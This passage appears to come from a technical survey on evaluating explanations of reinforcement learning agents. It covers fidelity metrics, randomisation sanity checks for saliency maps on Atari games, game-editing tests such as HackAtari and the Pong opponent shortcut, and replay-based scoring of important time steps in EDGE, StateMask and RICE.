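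- positive fidelity: |F(G) − F(G without S)|, which is large if the marked links were necessary;
- negative fidelity: |F(G) − F(S)|, which is small if the marked links suffice on their own;
- delta fidelity: the first minus the second;
- unfaithfulness: 1 − exp(−KL(F(G) ‖ F(S))), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It runs from 0, for identical outputs, towards 1.

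The car with two obstacle sensors shows why necessity and sufficiency need separate scores. Suppose each sensor is a link, and F is 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. An explanation that names only one firing sensor has a negative fidelity of 0, which is perfect, and a positive fidelity of 0, which is the worst possible. An explanation that names both sensors has a negative fidelity of 0 and a positive fidelity of 1.

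Delta fidelity, the difference between positive and negative fidelity, hides such trade-offs. Kailas and colleagues added a penalty during training that makes each robot concentrate its attention on fewer teammates. For GraphMask, an explainer that either keeps or drops each link, negative fidelity tended to improve and positive fidelity to get worse, so delta fidelity barely changed.

The penalty helped most with Attention Explainer, which presents the policy's own attention weights as the explanation. With the penalty, it did better on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness than GNNExplainer, the best method without the penalty. Some of that gain may come from the scale of the weights. A robot's attention weights add up to 1, so if it divides its attention equally among five robots, the explanation keeps each link at a strength of 0.2 and the complement keeps each at 0.8. Concentrated attention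 puts the strong links into the explanation and makes the two graphs more distinct, as Kailas and colleagues prove. The penalty also changes what the robots learn, so the better scores are for a different policy.

A graph with missing links is also an impossible input in these experiments, because every robot could always receive messages from every other robot. The policy was therefore never trained on such a graph.

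### Metrics that disagree

Other studies also find that fidelity metrics disagree, as zeroing and noise do in XRL-Bench. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises earlier work in which several popular fidelity metrics correlated only weakly, so the best method by one metric was often the worst by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD (which replaces removed features with more realistic values) usually produce different rankings.

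*DocXEval* (2026) computed correlations between metrics for models that process documents. Several metrics that remove features and measure the drop in output agreed strongly with one another, but two others, infidelity and monotonicity, agreed with none of the rest.

Infidelity is worth spelling out, because it asks more of an explanation than a ranking. It draws random changes I to the input and computes

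E[ ( w·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ],

the average squared error when the weights w serve to predict the change in output. In the hot greenhouse state (1, 4, 1), the sensitivity weights (3, 1, 0) predict every change exactly and have an infidelity of 0. The marginal Shapley weights (3, 4, 0) overstate the effect of a change in temperature by a factor of 4. Deletion with zeros reverses the verdict, with an area of 2.17 for the Shapley order and 2.5 for the sensitivity order.

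The measured agreement between two metrics also depends on whether results are pooled across datasets and models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that builds a predictor from an explanation and checks it against the original model. Its correlation with infidelity was 0.12 when all datasets and models were pooled. When the researchers instead ranked four explanation methods within each combination of dataset, model and data split, the correlation averaged 0.43 over 1,040 combinations. Someone choosing an explanation method for one agent needs the second kind of figure, which is why the XRL-Bench correlations above are calculated separately for each environment.

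*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that better measurement won't resolve these conflicts, because the metrics test different claims. It sorts the metrics into three groups. Infidelity tests whether the weights predict changes in the output. Deletion-style measures and the prediction gap on important features test whether the output depends on the marked features. Insertion and the prediction gap on unimportant features test whether the marked features are enough to support the output, or whether the others can vary without affecting it. Anyone who publishes a list of weights has to state which of these claims they are making, because the weights alone don't show it.

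For an agent, that statement should include the output as well as the features. Masked accuracy is the right test for a claim such as "These two features decide whether the cart moves left or right", while a noise test on the Q-value suits "The predicted return is most sensitive to these two features". On Cart Pole, TabularSHAP scores best on the first test and GradientSHAP on the second, although Integrated Gradients trails GradientSHAP by only 0.001.

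## Checking that a saliency map depends on what the agent learned

A saliency map can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the agent learned. In Pong, the ball and the paddles are almost the only objects on an empty background, so a program that outlined objects would highlight them for any agent, trained or not. To test for this problem, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's learned parameters with random numbers and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

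A saliency map can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" illustrates this with an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained network, yet its output on photographs looked strikingly like the maps from several popular saliency methods.

### Randomising the network

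The check has four steps:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same input.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, then the next, until nothing learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time to see which layers a map depends on. In a separate check, they trained a second network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

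On image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed, as they should, when layers of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The rank correlation between the maps' absolute pixel weights stayed high, but the correlation between their signed weights fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

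In the greenhouse, a feature's marginal Shapley weight is its coefficient times its distance from average. Suppose we draw three new coefficients from one normal distribution centred on zero. In the hot state (1, 4, 1), temperature still gets the largest absolute weight about 78% of the time, because it is 4 units above average and each light reading is only 1 above. Temperature's weight is as likely to be negative as positive. A map of absolute weights would look much the same as before, and it would be correct for both policies.

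Passing the check is weak evidence that a saliency map is correct. A faulty program that printed the greenhouse coefficients in reverse order, (0, 1, 3), would pass because its output would change with every new set of coefficients, even though it named the wrong light sensor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

### Five methods on four Atari games

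*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied the check to reinforcement learning, using deep Q-networks, which output one Q-value per action. The agents were trained on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. Each agent saw the last four frames of its game, reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels.

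All five methods alter the screen and observe how the Q-values respond:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity** covers a small square with one colour and scores it by the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
- **Noise Sensitivity** blurs a small circle and scores it by half the sum of the squared changes in all the Q-values.
- **RISE** hides random parts of the screen many times and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
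- **LIME** divides the screen into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, blanks random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the patches, known as Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC.
- **SARFA** turns the Q-values into probabilities and looks for pixels that affect the chosen action without changing how the other actions compare with one another.

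Huber and colleagues randomised the network from the output layer down and compared the saliency maps from before and after for 1,000 states per game. They used three similarity measures, which were Spearman's rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the edges in each small area. Pairs of random maps averaged below 0.04 on all three. The researchers also reversed the sign of each new map and kept the higher similarity, so a map that had only swapped positive and negative still counted as unchanged.

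All the methods except LIME and Noise Sensitivity passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods on image classifiers.

Randomising the agent changed LIME's maps a lot according to Spearman's correlation and SSIM, but their HOG correlation stayed very high. Huber and colleagues suspect that LIME's superpixels are the cause. LIME computes these patches from the screen alone, so the maps for the trained and randomised agents have the same patch boundaries, and HOG measures edges. This explanation is convincing because every patch can get a new weight while the boundaries stay the same. A study that used only HOG would have wrongly concluded that LIME's maps don't depend on what the agent learned.

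More seriously, Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer determines which action gets the highest Q-value. Huber and colleagues built two variants to find out why. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring each circle by the chosen action's Q-value alone, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

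The fault therefore lies in the scoring formula. Blurring a circle in the input changes the activations in the last hidden layer, and the output layer converts those changes into changes in the Q-values. A large change in the activations will produce a large change in some Q-value under almost any random weights, so a score that sums over all actions will also be large. For a single action, the effects of different hidden units can cancel out, and the weights determine where this happens.

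However, the successful variant differed in two ways. It measured the effect on one action instead of all of them, and it kept the sign of the change, which squaring had removed. Integrated Gradients shows how much the sign alone can matter. Scoring circles by the squared change in the chosen action's Q-value would separate the two effects.

### Q-value or advantage

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test that revealed 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen). They filled the hidden pixels either with black, which is close to the background in most Atari games, or with random shades. They then had to decide which output to record.

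A Q-value mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. The advantage removes the shared part by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, ·).

Suppose an agent in a maze can go left or right, and a ghost is waiting on the right.

| Screen | Q(left) | Q(right) | Advantage of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 10 | 8 | 1 | left |
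| Score display hidden | 4 | 2 | 1 | left |
| Ghost hidden | 10 | 12 | −1 | right |

Hiding the score display lowers the Q-value of going left by 6 but leaves the advantage of going left at 1. Hiding the ghost leaves that Q-value at 10 but reverses the decision. A test that records the Q-value of going left would rank the score display first and give the ghost no importance, while a test that records the advantage would do the opposite.

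The real Pac-Man maps show a similar split. In the maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never marked the in-game score as relevant, while the other methods often did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

The advantage can still change without affecting a decision. If the first row of the table had a third action with a Q-value of 0, the advantage of going left would be 10 − 6 = 4. A feature that lowers only the third action's Q-value, to −6, would raise this advantage to 6, but left would be the best choice either way. Using the gap between the two highest Q-values instead would avoid this problem.

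### What the insertion test found

The table shows the method with the largest average area under the insertion curve, where larger is better. The number in brackets is the area for a map of random numbers.

| Game | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
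| Breakout | LIME, Felzenszwalb 7.48 (2.13) | LIME, SLIC 0.71 (0.07) | LIME, Quickshift −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | random map 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | LIME, SLIC 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | random map 0.89 |

With black fill, Occlusion Sensitivity did well on Q-values and SARFA on advantages, except in Breakout, where LIME was strongest. With random fill, the methods mostly failed. The random map beat the method in 35 of the 56 combinations of method, game and recorded output (counting the three versions of LIME separately), compared with only 2 of 56 with black fill.

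Some of this reversal comes from the colour of the squares that Occlusion Sensitivity uses to cover parts of the screen. When Huber and colleagues changed them from black to grey, the method's Q-value result in Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the random-fill test and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black-fill test. Grey squares may suit the random-fill test because random shades average out to grey. Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can show in general which part of the screen mattered most. Each shows something narrower, such as which objects would have changed the agent's choice of action had they been absent.

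The Q-value areas also need careful interpretation. Huber and colleagues divided each curve by the Q-value of the full screen, so a curve that stayed at that value throughout would have an area of about 1. Occlusion Sensitivity's area of 5.65 in Frostbite means the agent often valued partly black screens far more highly than the full screen. A map with signed weights can produce such screens by first revealing features that raise the Q-value and leaving those that lower it until last. Noise Sensitivity can't order features this way because its scores are never negative.

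Huber and colleagues divided by the full screen's Q-value because this gave the lowest standard deviation in a trial on Pac-Man, between 1.14 and 2.06, compared with 5.16 to 10.17 for the raw Q-values. But dividing by Q-values that can be as high as 50 shrinks the spread simply by changing the units, so the lower standard deviation is little evidence of reliability.

### Tuning on the test

Every method in the study has settings, such as the size of the square or the number of random masks. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states. They scored them with the same insertion measures they later used to compare the methods, and kept the best combination that took no more than about three seconds per map.

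There is a good case for choosing a saliency method's settings through a systematic search. Researchers often adjust settings by eye until the maps look reasonable, which favours maps that match human expectations. Default settings made for photographs would put some methods at an unfair disadvantage on small Atari screens. Huber and colleagues did not use the randomisation check to choose settings, so its results are independent of the search.

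Ten states could easily be unrepresentative, so the researchers compared 22 candidate sets by how well each reproduced the ranking of 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity on 1,000 Pac-Man states. The best set had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking for advantages and 0.95 for Q-values. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the set was chosen as the best of 22, and they don't show that ten states are enough to rank settings for LIME or RISE. The search was also uneven, with 10 settings for Noise Sensitivity, 20 for SARFA, 40 for Occlusion Sensitivity and more than 4,800 for RISE and LIME combined.

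The final comparison used 1,000 states from each of four games, which would reveal settings that had done well on the ten tuning states only by chance. But more states can't correct a bias in the measure itself. If an insertion test with black fill gives higher scores to maps made with black squares, tuning will favor black squares, and they will score well again in the final test. This seems to have happened. Black had the best tuning score, averaged over black and random fill, for both Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA, even though both then did poorly with random fill.

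The time limit affected the results too. Occlusion Sensitivity's best setting, a square one pixel wide, had a tuning score of 6.76 but took 11 seconds per map, so the study used a square two pixels wide, which scored 2.33. The published ranking therefore compares the methods under a time limit, not at their best settings. It would be safer to tune on one kind of fill, rank on another, and also report the scores with default settings.

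### Problems with the check itself

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can decide the result of the randomisation check. If a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so a sound method will produce similar maps for both. They built tasks without this overlap, such as naming the espresso in a picture that pairs an espresso with a baboon. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves of the picture for a random one, so it passed the check. Atari screens with a few sprites on a plain background might cause the same overlap.

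In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined why Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation check but better when they covered the regions marked important. They found two causes, the first of which is noise. Two maps of random numbers are dissimilar whatever happens to the network, so noise improves a method's score. RISE and LIME rely on random samples, so two of their maps for the same unchanged agent would already differ a little. Testers could measure that difference first and use it as a baseline.

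The second cause is that randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of background, randomising later layers cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should be blank there both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. They conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

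The Noise Sensitivity map may accurately show how much each patch disturbs the Q-values as a whole, both before and after the output layer is randomized. Its failure on the randomization check shows that it doesn't explain why the agent chose a particular action.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check in two ways. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures

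(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before,

where complexity is the entropy of the map's values, so that a map should become more disordered when the network does. Averaging slightly narrowed the gaps between methods. The complexity version ranked the methods very differently from the original check and put Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of all three checks on a scale from 0 to 1, by testing whether they ignored small disturbances and reacted to large ones. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The repairs usually helped, but no version came close to 1.

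Researchers still use the check, but in forms that are hard to compare. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of an image classifier and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic because the check has known shortcomings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps.

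*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations that produce saliency maps, representing each one as a distribution over paths through the network. Its distance measure separated trained networks from randomised ones even where the maps looked alike, so similar maps don't prove that a method ignored the network's parameters. The comparison needs access to the network's internals, and it doesn't apply to methods like the five in the Atari study, which use only the agent's inputs and outputs.

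## Testing a causal claim by changing the game

A saliency map can depend on what the agent learned and still mislead its reader. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. A trained agent's saliency map may light up around the tunnel, which shows only that the pixels there affect the network's output. A reader may infer that the agent aims for the tunnel, but the map doesn't show whether the agent recognises tunnels or, separately, whether it steers the ball towards them.

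Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom test such claims. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that made claims based on saliency maps, 46 claims in total. Researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus in all 46 claims and offered an explanation of its behaviour in 40, but gave further experimental evidence for only 3. For one of those 3, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside it. The agent carried on without eating the pellet.

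Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that.

### A claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim in the same form:

{these objects} are salient, so the agent has learned {this representation}, which produces {this behaviour}.

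In Breakout, the claim is that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which makes it move the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, then on other screens a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also affect how it plays.

To test this, one can change the game state, the positions and other variables from which the game draws the screen. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which users can set these variables. Most saliency methods alter the pixels directly, which can give the network a picture that the game could never have drawn. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

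| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

A fat-hand edit alters more than the tester intended, so a change in the agent's response could have several causes. The same edit can be semantics-preserving for one claim and fat-hand for another. For example, sliding the Breakout wall sideways leaves the tunnel intact but changes the angle at which the ball must travel to reach it, which matters if the claim is about aiming.

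### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained their agents with A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and computed three types of saliency map: one based on gradients, one on blurring small regions, and one on covering whole objects. The tunnel became less salient when they slid the Breakout wall to the left and more salient when they slid it to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. Mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern either.

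This refutes the claim that the agent responds in the same way to any tunnel. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at a tunnel, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. The agent might have learned to aim only at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after the move would test the behaviour directly.

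The argument also assumes that a fixed network should give a concept about the same saliency wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues' simulated car is a counterexample. Its policy uses the remaining distance in the same way throughout, but that distance matters only near the braking point, so moving the car changes the distance's saliency.

### Changing the score

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues considered the claim that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. They changed the display in four ways:

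- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The results are averages over 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for the object-covering maps, from −0.10 to −0.02 for the blurring maps, and from 0.26 to 0.29 for the gradient maps. The paper gives gradient-map results for only three of the four changes.

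The paper's text says that all but one of the object-covering correlations are statistically insignificant, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). The p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 observations as independent, but successive moments of a game are not independent. In any case, a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variance. Even that correlation may be partly an artefact, because whenever the agent died, the researchers set saliency to zero and carried the last reward forward, so an early death lowered both numbers relative to the original game.

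Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, and these results support that. But changing the score damaged the agent's play, which supports part of what the map suggested, that the score influenced the agent. The experiment doesn't show that the agent used the score to find its way.

### Should saliency follow reward?

There is little reason to expect saliency to rise and fall with reward. Suppose the main light sensor in the greenhouse sticks at a reading of 5. The agent then cools far too much, and its reward falls sharply. Its sensitivity to that sensor is 3 both before and after the fault, so an accurate saliency method should give the sensor the same score both times.

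A fairer test would compare saliency with the agent's action in the same state. In Amidar, one could pause the game at many moments, swap the displayed score for another plausible one, and record how much the action probabilities change. If the saliency map is accurate, the probabilities should change most when the score is most salient.

Zuo and colleagues come closer to this with their importance maps for Super Mario Bros. When they removed a brick that Mario needed to jump over, the agent no longer chose to jump right. Removing the ground behind Mario did not change the action. These are a few illustrative examples, but they measure what the maps are supposed to explain.

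*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes computing the map for the predicted immediate reward instead of the Q-value. In a game where the agent fills holes in the ground, the Q-value maps focused on the scoreboard, which the paper calls putting the effect before the cause. The reward maps highlighted the agent's body and nearby ground, though not precisely. The paper argues that the reward maps are more informative about momentary behaviour. They may be, but the Q-value maps could still be right about what the network uses. As in Pac-Man, a network can use the score to predict rewards, and editing the scoreboard would show whether this one does.

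### Moving the enemies

The third claim Atrey and colleagues tested was that an Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and that this helped it avoid them. They recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. With the object-covering maps, the correlations after these moves ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, so distance had almost no effect on saliency.

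The blurring maps better illustrate the value of intervening. In ordinary play, all five enemies tended to be more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one differed significantly from zero. Watching the game alone would have given some evidence for an effect of distance, but that effect mostly disappeared under intervention. The paper's text reports no correlation for these maps, which understates the contrast in its table.

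For the gradient maps, every slope, correlation and p-value after intervention is listed as exactly zero. A slope of zero can't have a p-value of zero, so this looks more like a failed calculation than evidence of no effect.

The edit may also have been unrealistic, because Atari agents usually see several recent frames at once, and an enemy that teleports between frames looks different from one that walked. As in Breakout, the experiment measured saliency, not whether the agent avoided the enemies. An agent could dodge them even if their saliency did not depend on distance.

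### How far these results reach

The three cases show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Atrey and colleagues picked behaviours that seemed atypical, interesting or popular, and tested one type of agent on two games. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, since their aim was to demonstrate a method. They also warn that the method would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with a memory, because these could remember earlier edits.

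Huber and colleagues object that forming the hypotheses and checking them both rely on manual inspection of saliency maps. This is clearly true of forming them, because someone has to look at a map and decide that a patch of missing bricks is a "tunnel". The objection is weaker for checking them. In Amidar, the researchers averaged saliency over a box of fixed size and calculated correlations, which anyone with the code could repeat. In Breakout, however, they set no threshold for how much the saliency could change before the claim failed, so the verdict depends more on the reader's judgement. Testers could avoid this by choosing the threshold and the behaviour to measure before they edit the game.

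### The opponent in Pong

Later work has relied less on saliency and more on what the agent does when the game changes. The clearest example is the Pong agents mentioned earlier, which use the position of the opponent's paddle in place of the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut using an agent built to be readable. It converts the screen into objects and relations, such as the distance between two paddles, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. In the state they inspected, the tree used the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

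The readable agents, like the deep ones, fell to the level of random play once the opponent was invisible. A network might fail simply because a screen with one paddle is unfamiliar, but two further experiments make that explanation less likely.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects available to the readable agent and retrained it. The new agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Seeing the opponent is therefore unnecessary for playing well, even though the original agents depended on it.

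The other experiment keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this without the game's source code. The researchers find the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed and use it to tell when the ball is moving towards the agent. Whenever it is, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before, so an agent that tracks the ball should play at least as well.

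An agent trained with the DQN algorithm scored 19 in normal Pong and −15 against this opponent. An agent trained with IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. Training on Pong therefore does not always produce the shortcut, and a claim about one agent's reliance on the opponent should not be extended to another agent without a test.

### Editing many games

The Pong edits belong to a larger collection. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and Blüml and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. They tested deep agents from six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 rounds of play per version, though one algorithm, C51, was available for only some of the games. Their final human data cover 128 participants, recruited online, on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played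 a variation for 15.

The table gives some of the scores before and after the change. PPO is another widely used training algorithm.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
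| Space Invaders: shields shift by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Blüml and colleagues argue that most of the variations are simplifications, so a drop in performance must come from the agent having learned the wrong thing rather than from a harder game. This is a better test than using harder levels, where people would struggle too.

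The contrast is probably exaggerated, though. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers also chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. Some agents did benefit from other easier variations. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106.

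### What a lower score can mean

A lower score shows that the agent cannot cope with the change, but it may not show which feature the agent relied on. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen to rescue a young kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys removes both the danger and the agent's main source of points. The resulting score of zero shows that the agent never learned to make the rescue, not that it misperceived anything. Removing the monkeys is therefore a fat-hand change when the claim being tested is about which objects the agent recognises.

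Pairs of similar edits are more informative. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4, but turning all the bricks red left it at 413. The agent therefore depends on the appearance of the paddle and ball, but not of the bricks. As a check, Blüml and colleagues tested a PPO agent whose input marks the positions of objects but not their colours. Its score hardly changed when the paddle and ball turned red (259 before, 256 after).

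In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the PPO agent seems to be affected by where stopped cars are rather than by their lack of motion. Its score fell from 31 in the original game to 8 when all the cars stopped, but rose to 39 in a version that stops them at the edge. Testing only the first edit would have been misleading, because it would have suggested that the agent needs moving traffic.

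In Blüml and colleagues' tests, agents given objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by new colours, but most still did badly when the rules or movements changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) takes a simpler approach and blanks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object. This prevents an agent from relying on the background, but it couldn't by itself rule out the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle is also an object.

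### Measuring the drop

The size of a drop depends on the formula. Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of random play, R, from the agent's score, M, in each version of the game:

change = [ (M_edited − R_edited) − (M_original − R_original) ] / | M_original − R_original |.

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. Measured from that baseline, DQN's score fell from 39.6 to 5.6, a drop of 86%. IMPALA's fell by 10%, and the human players' rose by 55%. These percentages don't rank the players by skill, because the human players still lost badly to the opponent that stood still, while IMPALA beat it.

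*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler formula, (r_perturbed − r_unaltered) / r_unaltered, where r is the average reward over 10 rounds. For DQN in Pong, this gives −179%. For the human players, whose average rose from −15.2 to −12.2, it would give −20%, making an improvement look like a decline. The formula is unreliable for any game with negative scores, especially for agents early in training, which usually lose at Pong.

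That study's design is otherwise stronger than a test of one finished agent. It measures how much each of ten agents per algorithm attends to each object, and it tests their robustness to altered games every million training steps. Researchers can therefore check whether agents that attend more to an object also show a larger drop in performance when it changes, and whether the pattern holds across separate training runs.

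Blüml and colleagues warn that any fixed set of edits may become less useful as a test once developers start training on it. But new edits are becoming easier to make. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast, modifiable reimplementation of Atari games, includes replacement graphics that turn every object into a single-colour rectangle without changing the rules. A tester can therefore change a game's look and its rules separately to find out which of the two an agent depends on.

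## Scoring which moments decided the outcome

Editing a game can show what an agent responds to, but not which of its decisions won or lost a particular game. Some explanations therefore score time steps instead of features. A high score means that the return would have changed if the agent had acted differently at that step. In Pong, for example, an agent that has just hit the ball towards its opponent can move at random for a few steps without consequence, but a wrong move when the ball comes back loses the point. These scores differ from the weights that Wang and colleagues give to earlier moments, which concern the agent's present action rather than the return.

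### Replaying with random actions

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), introduced the usual test. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, describe it as follows:

1. Record an episode of L steps and rank the steps by importance.
2. Take the top K% and find the longest unbroken run among them, of length l.
3. Restart the episode and repeat the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
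4. Take random actions for the next l steps.
5. Let the agent play normally to the end.
6. Record d, the change in return.

The fidelity score is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d_max is the largest possible change in return. Higher is better here, but the original EDGE formula has the opposite sign.

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the return can range from 0 to 1. One method marks a run of 10 steps, and randomising it lowers the return by 0.5 on average. The score is log(0.5) − log(0.05) = log(10) = 2.30, using natural logarithms. Another method marks a run of 40 steps, and randomising it lowers the return by 0.8. Its score is only log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, because the larger drop in return is spread over four times as many steps. A score of zero means that the share of the possible return lost equals the share of the episode randomised.

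Dividing by length creates a problem when the marks are scattered. If a method's longest run is a single step, a loss of only 0.05 also gives log(0.05/0.005) = 2.30, and the rest of its marks go untested. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sliding a window of fixed width along the episode and testing the position with the highest average importance. It also averages the change in return before taking the logarithm, which matters in win-or-lose games, where d is zero whenever a replay has the same result, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

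The reverse test randomises the steps marked unimportant, which should leave the return almost unchanged. In the StateMask study, Cheng and colleagues ran this test on ten games, with 500 rounds of each, and the average return changed by 0 to 15%, with a mean of 5.2% across games. A small change supports the explanation only if the test randomised many steps. In five of the games, including CartPole, where the change was 0.00%, they gave no weight to the part of the training objective that encourages randomising more steps. An explanation that marked every step as important would also score 0.00%, because the test would randomise nothing, so papers need to report the share of steps randomised alongside the result.

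### EDGE, StateMask and RICE

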